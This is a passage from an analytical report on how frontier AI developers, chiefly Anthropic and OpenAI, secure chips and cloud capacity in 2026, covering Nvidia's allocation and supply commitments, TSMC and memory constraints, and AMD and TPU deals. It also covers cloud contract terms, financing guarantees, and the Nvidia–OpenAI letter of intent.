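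Higher-ranked buyers still face rationing. Mint's *'No more wafers'* recounts that Wei joked at the groundbreaking for TSMC's fifth plant in Arizona that he had no more wafers to share. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told the audience that he had once asked Wei for more capacity as a friend, and Wei had answered that Apple, AMD and Nvidia were his friends too. Broadcom has forecast that its revenue will double in its 2028 financial year, and UDN notes that this depends on its wafer supply.

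### How Nvidia divides its chips

Nvidia does not publish a rule for ranking its customers. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, told analysts in early 2024 that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and to avoid sending them to data centres that were not ready. These criteria leave Nvidia a lot of discretion, and its accounts show only the outcome of its decisions.

Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the quarter that ended in October 2026, while neoclouds, industrial companies and other enterprises bought $47.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The growth rates in the same article imply that the second group's share rose from 31% to 44% in a year. Hyperscalers also rent from neoclouds, so the chips are less widely spread than these shares suggest.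 Hyperscalers remain Nvidia's largest customers, and CIO Dive reported that Amazon agreed in August to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs.

Nvidia also influences who can buy by helping some customers to pay. It guarantees data-centre leases for certain neoclouds, with a maximum exposure of $3.5 billion. Under a further $32 billion of agreements, it sells neoclouds the hardware and can later take a share of their rental income above a guaranteed minimum. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all design chips that compete with Nvidia's, so Nvidia has a commercial reason to build up buyers that do not. Its help can come with conditions. Nvidia is supporting the credit of the Ohio campus that OpenAI will lease, and the campus will hold only Nvidia equipment, with limited exceptions.

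Ordering early protects a customer on price as well as supply. Nvidia's component costs rose in late 2026, but it kept the agreed prices on existing orders and expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% as a result. It plans new prices for its 2028 financial year, which begins around the end of January 2027, so customers who order later will probably pay more and wait longer.

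### Paying in advance

Nvidia secures its own place with suppliers by promising to buy years ahead. Its supply commitments have grown almost eightfold in a year.

| End of quarter | Nvidia's supply commitments |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion |
| April 2026 | $119 billion |
| July 2026 | $279 billion |
| October 2026 | $390 billion |

Fortune (2026) reported the two earliest figures, and the later ones come from Nvidia's own results. Memory accounts for most of the increase since April. Between July and October, Nvidia raised its commitments for the 2028 financial year alone from $87 billion to $203 billion. By comparison, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025. The comparison is loose because Nvidia's commitments also cover other parts and memory prices have risen steeply, but it indicates roughly how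 much future output one buyer has claimed.

The commitments give Nvidia a prior claim on scarce memory but do not end its shortage. In August its finance chief, Colette Kress, expected supply to lag demand until at least early 2028, according to Manufacturing Dive. Since memory makers cannot add much output quickly, their commitments to Nvidia also leave less memory for Google, Amazon and AMD.

Nvidia can lose money on supply commitments when demand disappears. In spring 2025, a new US licence requirement restricted sales of its H20 chip in China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and for parts it had agreed to buy, according to Game Industry Library (2025), which summarises a later Nvidia filing. By October 2025 it had earned only about $50 million from H20 sales under licence. A general fall in AI spending would affect far larger commitments. However, Nvidia can cancel,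 reschedule or adjust some agreements until it places firm orders, possibly at a cost, according to its quarterly report for the period to July (Nvidia, 2026). The $390 billion in commitments is therefore more than Nvidia is strictly bound to spend.

Nvidia also takes payment in advance, receiving $15.6 billion from customers in the first half of its 2027 financial year, twice as much as a year earlier and equal to about 9% of its revenue. But it gives some customers with investment-grade credit ratings between 90 days and a year to pay for large data centres. An AI developer that lenders regard as risky is unlikely to get such terms directly, which gives it another reason to rent chips that a hyperscaler has bought.

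### Paying for a supplier's factory

Some buyers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's production lines and EUV machines. In May 2026 *SK Hynix flooded with unprecedented offers from big tech firms*, a Reuters report in The Standard, described proposals from large technology companies, which it did not name. Some were for memory lines that would serve only the investor, and one concerned a plant that SK Hynix is building at Yongin in South Korea.

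SK Hynix was cautious because it already had plenty of cash, and a customer that paid for a production line could expect lower prices and some control over its output. It also had almost no spare capacity, so an investor would have had to wait for new lines. Another person involved told Reuters that suppliers feared regulators' attention and did not want to back the wrong company in the AI race.

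The memory makers preferred long contracts. One structure under discussion set a floor for each year's price to protect the supplier in a slump, and a ceiling to protect the buyer in a shortage. Another required customers to pay 30% to 40% in advance. Samsung described its recent agreements as binding, unlike earlier long-term ones, but gave no details. Memory buyers have a history of cancelling when prices fall, so the value of such a contract depends on whether the supplier could make them pay.

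Smaller suppliers have been more willing to take the money. *Amkor, Nvidia widen AI packaging partnership as US capacity expands* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in July that Nvidia would prepay Amkor, an American packaging company, to expand in the United States. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes deals Nvidia announced in October with six suppliers of packaging, testing, optical parts and substrates (the boards on which chip packages sit). The Amkor agreements total nearly $3 billion and cover plants in Arizona and South Korea, according to *NVIDIA expands manufacturing with Amkor, Foxconn, Kinsus, Samsung, SPIL, TSMC* (Trend, 2026). Nvidia is also putting billions of dollars into new lines at SPIL, a Taiwanese packaging company.

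These deals reserve capacity for Nvidia, but it will take years to become available. Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, plans to increase the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the present level, and the additional output is due in the third quarter of 2028, according to Nvidia (2026). SPIL's new lines should be ready by mid-2029. Neither expansion does much for a developer that needs chips in 2027, and rival chip designers may find the new lines already reserved.

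Chip suppliers may also start to finance their buyers. Samsung and SK Hynix now depend so heavily on AI spending that the industry is discussing whether they should do this. Hsiao (2026) warns in *South Korean chipmakers face financing dilemma behind AI memory demand* that a supplier who lends to a customer to protect its orders loses both the orders and the loan if the customer's investment fails.

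### Designing one's own chips

A company that designs its own chip no longer needs an allocation from Nvidia and avoids paying Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%. Google has gone furthest with its TPUs, followed by Amazon with Trainium. Microsoft and Meta also have chip programmes, but Epoch AI notes that they produce far fewer chips, which suggests that a design alone is not enough. A company also has to write the software, order in volume and persuade a foundry to make the chip.

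Developers can rent these chips without designing their own. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic signed an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. The deal reduces Anthropic's need for Nvidia but increases its dependence on Google, a competitor.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced a plan for 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI would design and Broadcom would help develop. They scheduled the first racks for the second half of 2026 and the last for the end of 2029. Earlier in 2025, Reuters had reported that TSMC would make OpenAI's first chip on its 3-nanometre process, with HBM beside the processor. Broadcom must therefore secure TSMC capacity for OpenAI's chip as well as for Google's TPUs, including those Anthropic will use. If TSMC gives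 Broadcom less than it asks for, two rival developers may both have to wait for chips.

Amazon's purchase of 2 million more Nvidia GPUs shows that even an established in-house chip programme is far from replacing Nvidia. Cloud customers want Nvidia's chips because their software already runs on them, and Amazon cannot get enough Nvidia chips or enough of its own.

### Buying from AMD

AMD, the main alternative seller of GPUs, has offered developers stock in return for orders. In October 2025 it agreed to supply OpenAI with up to 6 gigawatts of GPUs over several years, beginning with 1 gigawatt of its MI450 chips in the second half of 2026. The deal gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it takes delivery of the chips and as AMD's share price reaches set targets, the highest being $600.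 At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion.

The warrants give OpenAI a strong reason to complete its purchases and give AMD a large customer that other buyers will notice. They do not oblige TSMC to make the chips. AMD's shareholders bear the direct cost because their stake in the company shrinks. OpenAI has to adapt its software to a second kind of GPU, and some of its reward depends on AMD's share price, which it cannot control.

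In July 2026 Anthropic agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's MI450-series GPUs, with deployment from the first half of 2027. AMD agreed in turn to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD*, 2026). AMD will also use Claude to improve ROCm, the software that developers need to run models on its chips. Weak software has long been a reason to stay with Nvidia, so a better ROCm may make other buyers more willing to choose AMD.

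Meta has also agreed to buy up to 6 gigawatts, which brings the three agreements to as much as 14 gigawatts. If AMD's chips needed as many CoWoS wafers per gigawatt as Nvidia's GB200, about 33,000, the agreements would take about 460,000 wafers, more than Nvidia used for all its customers in 2025. The MI450 is a different chip, so the true number could be much higher or lower, and AMD can spread the work over several years. Even so, AMD can fulfill the agreements only if TSMC continues to raise its allocation. Morgan Stanley links the increase it expects in 2027 to demand for processors that run AI agents, so some of that capacity may go to AMD's server processors instead of its GPUs.

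AMD's design also needs more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the scarcest component. One of its Helios racks holds 72 GPUs and 31 terabytes of HBM, or about 430 gigabytes per GPU, 50% more than Nvidia's competing Rubin system. A developer that turns to AMD to escape a shortage of Nvidia chips therefore relies even more on the memory makers.

### What several chip types protect against

SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic, Meta and others buy from several suppliers to avoid bottlenecks. Anthropic has the widest range of suppliers of any independent developer. It trains Claude on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and will add AMD's GPUs in 2027. But TSMC makes the wafers for all four chip designers and packages nearly all of their chips, and the same three companies supply their high-bandwidth memory.

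For example, suppose a developer expects 100 units of new compute next year. It can order them all from Nvidia or 25 from each of four designers. Suppose also that a memory shortage would reduce every designer's output by the same proportion.

| Event | Loss if Nvidia supplies everything | Loss if four designers supply equal parts |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's new chip arrives a year late | 100 | 25 |
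| TSMC moves a tenth of Nvidia's allocation to the other three | 10 | At most 2.5 |
| A memory maker with half of all HBM output stops | About 50 | About 50 |
| TSMC stops production | 100 | 100 |

Buying chips from several designers protects a developer against any one designer's mistakes, prices and preferences. It also protects against TSMC's choices among its customers, because the developer has a claim on chips from whichever of its suppliers gains capacity. Spreading the chips across cloud hosts protects against the loss of a host. But engineers must adapt software tuned for one chip before it runs well on another. A developer also cannot always move a large training run to a different chip type partway through, so spare capacity of another type may be more useful for serving users than for training.

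None of this helps against the events in the lower rows of the table. The assumption of equal cuts favours the diversified developer. In a memory shortage, suppliers would have to decide which contracts to honour first, and Nvidia has by far the largest known commitments. A developer with AMD or Google chips on order could therefore lose more than one that had stayed with Nvidia. SK Hynix sold more than half of all HBM in 2025, so an accident at its plants would come close to the example in the table.

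A few chips avoid one of the shared suppliers. Cerebras, an American company, builds very large processors that need no HBM because their memory is on the same silicon, but TSMC makes those too. Samsung is trying to win AMD as a foundry customer, and Chen (2026) reported in July, in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, that the shortage was pushing orders towards other foundries and packaging companies. Such orders would reduce the shared risk only when another foundry makes advanced AI processors in large numbers.

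The quickest way to reduce dependence on Taiwan is to package chips elsewhere. TSMC's Phoenix plant can already make the processor dies for Nvidia's Blackwell, and Amkor's new lines in Arizona could package them with memory from South Korea. Nvidia has prepaid for that capacity, so its customers would get priority.

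## How developers contract with cloud hosts

Once Nvidia or Google has allocated chips, most frontier developers rely on a cloud host to install them in a building with enough power to run them. The contract between developer and host sets out who pays if chips arrive late, if the developer needs fewer than it ordered, or if one side wants to leave. Companies rarely publish these contracts, but Anthropic had to describe its own in the prospectus for its November 2026 share offering, so its case is the best documented.

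### What a large contract contains

The developer and the host agree on an amount of capacity, in chips or megawatts, and usually on the type of chip. In August 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent about 460 megawatts of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips for six years from Nscale, a neocloud based in London, for $45 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic to rent AI computing power from Nscale for $45 billion*. That comes to about $16 billion a year per gigawatt. Hosts usually deliver capacity in stages, called tranches, each with its own delivery date.

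Many of the largest contracts are take-or-pay. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. If it spends less, it must pay the difference under a true-up clause, as Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains. If Anthropic needed only $90 billion of computing, it would still owe the other $20 billion. Its contract with Google has a similar clause. The minimum assures the host of revenue, which it can borrow against to build. In return, the developer gets capacity that the host cannot promise to someone else.

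Contracts protect developers against late delivery in different ways. Nscale bills Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Lambda, another neocloud, has a $41.3 billion contract with Anthropic, and either company can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda does not secure the lease on its building in time. Terms like these save the developer from paying for chips it does not have, but if a host fails during a shortage, the developer has to look for other chips when most capacity is already booked.

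A developer would recover little by suing its host. Amazon's standard customer agreement excludes lost profits and caps Amazon's liability at what the customer paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Large customers negotiate their own caps and seldom disclose them, but a host is unlikely to accept liability for a model that reaches the market six months late. Hosts also commonly exclude liability for events beyond their control, such as earthquakes and government orders.

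The table lists the main grounds on which Anthropic can end its largest contracts. It leaves out the contracts with SpaceXAI, which either side can cancel at short notice from early 2027. An uncured material breach is a serious breach that the other side does not fix within the time the contract allows.

| Supplier | Amount | Ends | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased Google chips) | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
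| Google | About $121 billion | July 2033 | Uncured material breach |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Uncured material breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Uncured material breach, or for tranches not delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Missed delivery or availability targets, uncured material breach |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Missed delivery milestones, uncured material breach, no lease on the building |

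Most of these terms come from Tom's Hardware's reading of the prospectus. The neoclouds carry more of the delivery risk than Google and Amazon do, probably because they have shorter track records and need a large customer before anyone will lend to them. Public accounts describe Anthropic's exit rights in far more detail than those of its hosts. The Broadcom leases are an exception, since neither side can cancel them unless the other defaults.

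### What each kind of access guarantees

A developer can also rent chips by the hour, without any of these clauses. On-demand customers pay only for what they use and can stop at any time, but the host does not promise that chips will be available when they ask. Hosts also rent out idle chips at a discount but can take them back, and Amazon gives two minutes' warning. Both arrangements suit short experiments, but not a three-month training run on thousands of linked chips.

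| Kind of access | What the developer can count on | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| On demand | No bill for idle chips | Chips may be unavailable, and the price can rise |
| Reserved capacity | A set amount for a set period, usually at a set price | Paying for chips it no longer needs; late delivery |
| Dedicated data centre | A site built around its own needs | A longer commitment; delays in construction or power |
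| Owned chips | No host can take them back or rent them to someone else | The full cost, falling resale value, and the need for a building |

Anthropic has moved down this table. It began as an ordinary cloud customer of Amazon and Google. Amazon then dedicated its Rainier campus to Anthropic's models. Under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic now leases the computing equipment while other companies provide the land, power and daily operation of data centres, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), a summary of reporting by Fortune. This gives Anthropic control over design and makes it less dependent on companies that compete with it.

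A developer that leases chips from one company and a building from another also takes on a risk that cloud customers avoid. If the building is not finished, the developer could owe rent on chips it has nowhere to install. A cloud host that has chips but no finished building cannot deliver, and under a contract like Nscale's it does not get paid.

### Leased chips and the lenders behind them

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which lenders committed $34.5 billion to a company created to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. Anthropic's rent repays the debt, and the racks are the collateral.

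Lenders worry that Anthropic might stop paying, so Broadcom, which earns money from every TPU sold, has guaranteed $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and then cover what the guaranteed lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. The largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75% interest and the unguaranteed $4.5 billion pays 8.5%, partly because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first.

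In October 2026 banks and the investment firm Blackstone arranged another $63 billion along similar lines, with equipment due from 2027. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) reports that KBRA, a credit rating agency, said TPUs are harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them. Lenders therefore depend heavily on Broadcom's promise.

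A similar arrangement covers the buildings, with Google as the guarantor. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data centres. They will lease these to Fluidstack, a neocloud, which will supply them to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying at Lake Mariner in New York State, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or fund a payment that ends it.

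Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The evidence for this is good, since lenders provided nearly $50 billion for a programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. But the guarantees protect the lenders rather than Anthropic's access. Anthropic could lose the racks if it missed its payments, and if Fluidstack failed, Google might become the new tenant of Anthropic's data centre.

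### How much Anthropic has committed

Press reports in 2026 put Anthropic's commitments at figures ranging from $55 billion to $901 billion. Most of the difference comes from new contracts, and the rest from what each report counted.

| As of | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $55 billion | Minimum purchases only, without leases |
| Early to mid-2026 | $417 billion | Agreements beginning in 2026 and 2027, including leases |
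| End of June 2026 | $265.6 billion | Minimum purchases only |
| September 2026 | At least $518 billion | Expected spending with six partners, some of it cancellable |
| 26 October 2026 | $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware's sum of minimums, maximums and estimates |
| 2 November 2026 | $895.4 billion | Committed spending to 2045, including leases and data centres |
| 10 November 2026 | $900.9 billion | The same measure, updated |

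UA.News dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, which seems too early. The leases with Broadcom, the minimums with Google and Amazon and an earlier Microsoft minimum of $31.4 billion add up to almost exactly that sum, but Anthropic didn't sign the large Google and Amazon commitments until the spring of 2026.

CNA reported that about 80% of the September figure of $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. The same four suppliers accounted for that 80%, with Google then at $111.1 billion. The remainder was up to $84.5 billion for SpaceXAI and about $20 billion for AMD. In *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), IBTimes UK warned against treating the higher October estimates as fixed liabilities, since they mix firm minimums with spending that may never happen.

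Even the November total leaves out some planned spending. Anthropic expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on Google's chips and more than $20 billion with AMD, but neither agreement fixes an amount, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

### Hosts that invest, sell and compete

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply much of Anthropic's computing capacity, and 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through relationships with their cloud businesses. All three develop competing models and have invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, according to CNA.

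Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and can invest another $20 billion. It has also promised up to $15 billion of financing in $5 billion instalments. Each instalment depends on Anthropic reaching a set amount of computing capacity, so Anthropic gets more financing as it grows as a customer. Amazon has little formal control over Anthropic because its stake cannot exceed 12%, its shares carry no votes, and it has no seat on the board.

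These investments give the hosts a reason to keep Anthropic supplied with chips, since a shortage would hurt the value of their stakes as well as their cloud revenue. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon booked a $9.5 billion gain on its stake, and most of Alphabet's reported $10.7 billion of gains on shares probably came from Anthropic too, going by NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*.

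Anthropic reported in its draft prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly regarded it as a competitor and had been unwilling to provide all the capacity it needed, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026). A host refusing to expand a contract is probably a more realistic danger than a host ending one. Ending a signed contract would be public and have legal consequences, while a host that declines to expand one can say that it has no chips to spare, which may well be true.

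Neoclouds do not sell rival models and often have land and power ready, but they may fail. Forkast reported that Volta was seven months old when it signed a $10 billion deal with Anthropic, and that J.P. Morgan issued a $1.3 billion standby letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay if its client does not) to shift some of the credit risk away from Volta. Fortune (2025) reported in November that CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had $9.7 billion in bills coming due and that its operating margin had shrunk from 20% to 4%.

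### OpenAI's move away from a single host

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, becoming its main investor and exclusive cloud provider. The arrangement gave OpenAI capacity that no lender would then have financed, but OpenAI could not buy capacity elsewhere when Microsoft had too little. In 2024 OpenAI began to use Oracle's data centres with Microsoft's agreement.

In January 2025, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to host OpenAI but kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it each new order before going to another host. That right ended in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised as a more conventional company. In exchange, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft kept a stake of about 27% in OpenAI.

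Within days of gaining this freedom, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon to reduce its dependence on Microsoft, according to InfoCom's *Νέα συμμαχία στην AI* (2025), a Greek trade report. It had already contracted with CoreWeave for up to $22.4 billion and with Oracle for 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI enlarged its Amazon contract by $100 billion over eight years. Amazon now finances and hosts both leading independent developers. In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI revised their terms again, allowing OpenAI to sell its products through any cloud.

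Spending has moved more slowly than the contracts. OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 show total costs of $34 billion. Close to half of that, and about 81% of the cost of serving customers, went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A developer that has contracts with five hosts may still depend on one until the others finish building.

OpenAI's commitments also look larger relative to its revenue than Anthropic's do. In late 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts. By April 2026 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, was reportedly worried that the company might be unable to honour more than $600 billion of future compute commitments, a report that OpenAI called "ludicrous", according to the Generative AI Newsletter. In the second quarter of 2026 OpenAI had revenue of nearly $7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion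 (The Next Web, *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*). Its sales have since risen to an annual rate of about $50 billion.

### Ordering too little

Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so it would have ordered most of its capacity for spring 2026 between late 2024 and spring 2025. It earned $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 and about $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, growth it could not reasonably have planned for when it placed those orders. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told developers in May that the company had planned to grow about tenfold in 2026 but was on a pace that could make it 80 times as big, according to The New York Times, as quoted in Parekh's *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth*.

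Customers noticed the shortage in March, when Claude's usage limits tightened at busy times. TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026) criticized Anthropic for leaving the news to an engineer on social media, with no official announcement. In April Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that growth had hurt reliability and performance, especially at peak hours.

Anthropic eased its usage limits within weeks once it found a finished data centre. In May it rented SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, stopped lowering usage limits at peak hours for individual subscribers to its coding tool, and doubled the tool's five-hour limits on most paid plans, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. The speed of the change suggests that a lack of chips had caused most of the trouble.

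In the third quarter, demand again exceeded the capacity Anthropic had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at considerably higher prices than in its long-term contracts. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, though the loss included a $2 billion charge for matching donations.

### Data centres that wait for power

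A developer can order the right amount of compute and still get it late because the host cannot power the building. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that chip supply was no longer his problem, because he had chips in stock but too few powered buildings to put them in. Around the same time, CoreWeave lowered its 2025 revenue forecast because a company building one of its data centres was behind schedule.

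Securing power takes time because a site needs a grid connection, permits and often new generating equipment, all of which depend on parties outside the contract. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Any reform would come too late for most of the capacity due in 2027.

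Developers have responded by lowering their demands. Anthropic wanted very large sites but has become willing to consider some as small as 50 megawatts, with batteries and natural gas to supplement the grid, according to *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. Sites that small are better suited to running models for customers than to training them. Some hosts generate their own electricity, and Nscale plans a power plant beside the West Virginia campus that Anthropic will use. Anthropic itself reportedly committed $3.4 billion to gas-fired generators in September.

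Ordinary construction problems also cause delays. TeraWulf, which is building Lake Mariner, had to compete for electricians with the owners of the Buffalo Bills' new football stadium. TeraWulf and Anthropic asked the local union for the names of travelling electricians, although hiring them would make the project more expensive. Anthropic also buys cooling systems and other equipment itself so that operators can install chips sooner.

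### Ordering too much

Anthropic's bills are mostly fixed, and it would still owe its cloud hosts their minimum payments if its revenue fell. Usage-based sales brought in 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), and customers who pay this way can cut their spending without breaking any agreement if they find a cheaper model.

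Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of its commitments in the year to 30 September 2027. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, and the share of revenue that the payments would take depends on how fast sales grow. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) puts revenue over the next four quarters at about $200 billion if the latest growth rate of 47% a quarter holds. The table below starts from $17 billion and applies that rate and four lower ones.

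| Revenue growth per quarter | Revenue in the year to September 2027 | Commitments due as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 47% (the latest rate) | $195 billion | 36% |
| 25% | $123 billion | 58% |
| 10% | $87 billion | 81% |
| None | $68 billion | 104% |
| Minus 10% | $53 billion | 134% |

Compute took 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, and other costs, excluding the donation charge, took about a third. If those other costs stay at the same share of revenue, Anthropic breaks even when compute takes about two-thirds. That requires revenue growth of about 18% a quarter, or nearly a doubling in a year. This is a rough estimate, because payments due in a year are not the same as that year's expenses, and Anthropic may need more short-term capacity. Even so, sales growth can slow a great deal before the contracts become a problem, though sales must keep rising.

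The deals look harder to pay for in later years. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once all the capacity has arrived, or one and a half times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. That would be a little over half of the $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue that Anthropic has forecast for 2028. About $37 billion of the yearly cost is for the SpaceXAI contracts, which Anthropic can cancel if demand falls. The remaining $66 billion or so is close to its current annualized revenue. However, the supplier can also withdraw most of the compute that Anthropic can cancel, including when demand is strong.

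After its share sale Anthropic has about $230 billion in cash, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026), enough to cover more than three years of payments at the 2027 level. It can also pay some of the rent on its leased chips by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are debt that the holder can exchange for shares, at 9% interest. If Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the agreement, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, so the credit is most expensive when Anthropic is most likely to need it.

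## Access that rests on letters of intent and short notice periods

Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments for years, whether or not it uses the capacity. Other large deals bind the parties much less. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Five months later it had replaced the plan with a smaller one, without breaking any contract. SpaceX rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic for a fee that should reach $3.1 billion a month, and from early 2027 SpaceX can end the deal on 90 days' notice. How far a developer can rely on such access depends on what the supplier would lose by withdrawing and how quickly the developer could find other chips.

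### Four degrees of commitment

The weakest basis for access is goodwill, with no signed agreement. A letter of intent records the main terms of a planned deal but usually leaves both sides free to drop it. A contract that can be cancelled on notice requires the supplier to provide capacity until the notice period ends. An option gives its holder the right to buy on agreed terms until a set date.

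| Arrangement | What the developer can enforce | If the supplier changes its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | Nothing | Access can stop at any time |
| Letter of intent | Usually nothing, sometimes a duty to negotiate honestly | The planned deal lapses |
| Contract cancellable on notice | Delivery until the notice period ends | Access stops after, for example, 90 days |
| Option held by the developer | Delivery of the agreed amount, if the developer asks in time | The supplier still has to sell |

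The order of the last two rows depends on when the developer needs the chips. An option supplies nothing until its holder uses it, so a developer in the middle of a training run would prefer the cancellable contract. The option is better for next year's capacity.

An option also protects only the company that holds it. Nvidia has the option to extend its support to the second half of the Ohio campus that OpenAI will lease, so OpenAI cannot count on support for that half. Similarly, announcements of "up to" a certain number of gigawatts rarely make clear which side may stop below that number.

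### Nvidia's letter to OpenAI

Under a letter of intent from September 2025, OpenAI would build data centres with at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. According to Kumar, in *Why Nvidia scrapped its $100 bn OpenAI deal for a $30bn investment*, Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in ten instalments of $10 billion over several years as the capacity grew, and OpenAI would take millions of Nvidia's processors. Much of the money would therefore have returned to Nvidia as payment for chips. The letter offered OpenAI a way to pay for compute but did not guarantee it a place in Nvidia's queue.

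OpenAI expected to close its agreement with Nvidia within weeks, but the negotiations never got past the early stages, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *Nvidia is reportedly investing $20 billion in OpenAI* (2026). In December, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, confirmed that the companies had no final agreement. Nvidia had also left the deal out of its $500 billion revenue forecast, which reflected the status of the letter of intent more accurately than the announcement had.

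The Journal reported at the end of January 2026 that the plan had stalled, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had privately criticised what he saw as a lack of discipline in OpenAI's business and worried about its competitors. Two days later he told reporters in Taipei that the $100 billion "was never a commitment" (Wu, 2026, *Pledge to invest $100 bn in OpenAI was 'never a commitment': Nvidia*). He said OpenAI had invited Nvidia to invest up to that amount, and Nvidia would decide on each funding round separately.

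By 20 February Nvidia was close to finalising a purchase of up to $30 billion of OpenAI's shares in place of the instalments. OpenAI would get less money, but the amount would no longer depend on how many gigawatts it deployed.

Nvidia next promised to back a campus in Pike County, Ohio, that OpenAI will lease for 20 years. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank, is developing the site. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so lenders wanted a financially stronger company behind the project. In July 2026 the Journal reported that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion. Nvidia's shares fell 5%, and by mid-August the proposal was below $120 billion and covered only half the site, according to *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI* (Dina, 2026). The companies signed on 17 August with a cap of $105 billion, according to Fortune (2026), citing Nvidia's filing with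 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator.

| Date | What Nvidia offered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Up to $100 billion, in stages, as OpenAI deployed 10 gigawatts | Letter of intent |
| February 2026 | Up to $30 billion for OpenAI shares | Close to final on 20 February |
| July 2026 | A guarantee of about $250 billion for the Ohio campus | Under discussion |
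| August 2026 | A guarantee capped at $105 billion for the first 4.25 gigawatts | Signed |

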